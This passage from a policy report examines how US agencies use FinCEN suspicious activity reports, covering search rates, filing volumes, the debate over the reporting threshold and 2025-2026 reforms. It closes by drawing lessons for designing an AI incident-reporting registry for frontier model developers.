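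| Agency | Used reports in investigations | Searched FinCEN's portal | Searched an agency's own system | Received referrals or alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Criminal Investigation | 95% | 77% | 81% | 71% |
| Drug Enforcement Administration | 81% | 64% | 44% | 42% |
| FBI | 73% | 26% | 63% | 45% |
| Homeland Security Investigations | 68% | 43% | 55% | 32% |
| Secret Service | 63% | 50% | 32% | 40% |
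| US Attorneys' Offices | 60% | 18% | 23% | 46% |

An agency's use of the reports appears tied to whether its staff can search them directly. Ranking the agencies by whichever of the two kinds of search their staff used more gives the same order as ranking them by overall use. The FBI's experience shows that an agency can do without the portal if it has the data in its own system. Referrals show no such pattern, since prosecutors received them more often than drug investigators but used the reports much less. However, a comparison of six agencies with different missions cannot establish a cause, and IRS investigators would probably search financial records often under any system.

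Police departments without direct access to the reports can ask FinCEN or a state coordinator to search on their behalf, but GAO estimated that only 4% to 8% of more than 15,000 state and local departments did so in 2018. The estimate is rough because it assumes each department that asked made five or ten requests a year. Among large local departments, 87% had staff assigned to financial crime, so a lack of relevant cases cannot fully explain why so few asked.

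GAO found several obstacles to using the reports. Some departments may not know that the reports exist, and FinCEN had no plan for telling them. A department requesting a search must give a case number, so it cannot search for leads to open a case, and it must make a new request each time the results suggest another name. FinCEN restricts direct access to protect confidentiality and limit its oversight costs, and it refused about 39% of the 103 applications it received from 2015 to 2018. GAO recommended written procedures to promote wider use, and FinCEN agreed. But 464 agencies had direct access in December 2018, and the number was the same in fiscal 2025.

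Nobody appears to have measured the effect of training on searches. Both have grown, but so has the number of reports.

### Millions of reports and few known results

Firms filed 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022 and about twice the 2019 total. Authorised users made more than 2.52 million searches through the portal, up from over 2.3 million the year before. Federal agencies with the data in their own systems made another 61.4 million. These searches also cover cash reports and older filings, and the total does not measure how many people read a result.

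The most direct evidence that suspicious activity reports start cases comes from the IRS, whose chief of criminal investigation, Guy Ficco, said the data is "often the first signal that something isn't right" (IRS (2026)). The IRS searched the data in 94% of its criminal cases that year, but only 11.7% of new investigations began with a filing, according to FinCEN. The main subject had at least one filing in 88.6% of new cases, so investigators mostly use the reports to build cases that began in other ways.

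The share of reports that lead to anything depends heavily on what one counts.

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement had viewed the report, by December 2019 | At least 60% of SARs | Viewing a report may not affect a case |
| Law enforcement contacted the bank about the report, 2017 | Median of 4% of SARs | Banks cannot see most searches |
| The report named a subject of an FBI case in one of five programmes, fiscal 2025 | 20,132 SARs, about 0.4% of the year's filings | Covers one agency, and some reports may count twice |

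The first figure comes from FinCEN and predates the doubling in filings. The second comes from *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey of 19 institutions by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks. The banks wanted lighter rules, so a low figure suited them. The figure also leaves out investigators who read a SAR but never called the bank. The third is a little lower than in fiscal 2023, when FinCEN linked 21,927 SARs to similar FBI work, according to RegReport (2024).

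FinCEN has an interest too, since it must justify the burden it places on banks. In its survey of about 1,400 portal users, 91% of those who search the data found it valuable. The survey leaves out people who never use the portal, and FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness.

The banks' 4% is a share of reports and GAO's 72% is a share of investigators, so most investigators could use SARs even if most SARs go unused. For example, if 30,000 investigators each relied on five different SARs a year, they would use 150,000, or about 3% of the 4.8 million filed in 2025.

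### What a higher threshold would remove

Reviewing 4.8 million SARs for ten minutes each would take about 400 people working full time for a year, not counting any follow-up on leads. Banking associations worried about the volume, but several law enforcement officials told GAO it did not trouble them much because they search the reports electronically.

A report that nobody needs when it arrives can become useful later. If a bank reports an odd $6,000 deposit in 2023 and police arrest the depositor in 2026, an agent who searches the name will find the account. Analysts can also use a large collection of reports to answer questions that nobody had asked when the reports came in. In August 2026, FinCEN published an analysis of 67,540 reports from 2023 to 2025 linked to suspected human smuggling. The number of such reports fell by 62% in 2025, and money transmitters and similar businesses filed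 about 97% of the total.

FinCEN's analysis found that raising the SAR threshold from $5,000 to $10,000 would have cut banks' 2018 filings by 21%, or roughly 200,000 reports. Investigators feared losing leads, though one official already searched only for reports above the current threshold. Most of the increase would make up for inflation, since the $5,000 threshold FinCEN set in 1996 was worth about $8,000 in 2018 dollars.

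Raising the threshold might also save banks little. SAR work made up an average of 25% of direct compliance costs at 11 banks that GAO studied, but three industry associations did not expect a higher threshold to reduce costs much. Banks would still have to monitor transactions and research the suspicious ones. This weakens the case for raising the threshold, even though many reports go unread.

### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

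Bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would raise the threshold to $10,000. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators tried to reduce defensive filing more directly by telling banks that a deposit close to $10,000 is not by itself a reason to file a SAR, and that they do not have to document a decision not to file. This removes some of the paperwork that made not filing a report more work than filing one.

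In April 2026, FinCEN proposed new rules for compliance programmes that would have banks put more effort into high-risk customers and less into low-risk ones. FinCEN acknowledges that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. Federal banking supervisors would also have to consult FinCEN about significant enforcement (Mondaq's *Modernizing BSA/AML Compliance*). If banks trust these assurances, the number of reports filed out of fear should fall, but the TD Bank penalty gives banks a strong reason to remain cautious.

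Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program* notes that the proposal does not change the SAR requirements or require agencies to disclose more about how they use the reports. Banks would have more freedom to choose what to examine but would not learn which of their past reports had been useful.

FinCEN has also delayed or dropped plans to expand data collection. It postponed investment advisers' duty to file SARs from January 2026 to January 2028 (Bolter 2026, *FinCEN Finalizes 2028 Compliance Date For Adviser AML Programs*). In November 2026 it withdrew a plan to make firms collect identifying details on smaller cross-border payments (Keely 2026, *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*).

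### Applying the system to AI incidents

About 335,000 firms and other filers report to FinCEN, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. An AI office could therefore set a much lower reporting threshold than California's and still have people read every report. It would face defensive filing only if it heavily penalized failures to report and gave no feedback on which reports were useful.

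Automatic matching would be harder for AI incident reports than for bank reports, which contain names and account numbers that an investigator can search exactly. AI incident reports would need similar identifiers, such as the model version and the websites or accounts that an agent had reached. An official who heard about an attack on RubyGems could then check whether any developer had reported its agents using the site.

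FinCEN can also ask banks to search their own records. It sends them the names of people whom investigators reasonably suspect of terrorism or money laundering, and the banks have 14 days to report any matches. In fiscal 2025, 1,065 such requests covered 6,883 subjects and produced 64,259 positive responses. An AI office with the legal power to do so could send every frontier developer a description of a new kind of failure and require it to search its logs. In July, Anthropic voluntarily reviewed its logs and found incidents it had missed.

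Federal investigators search banks' suspicious activity reports because they have open cases and the reports save them weeks of work. An AI office that rarely opens a case would have much less reason to search its registry, even with good data and software.
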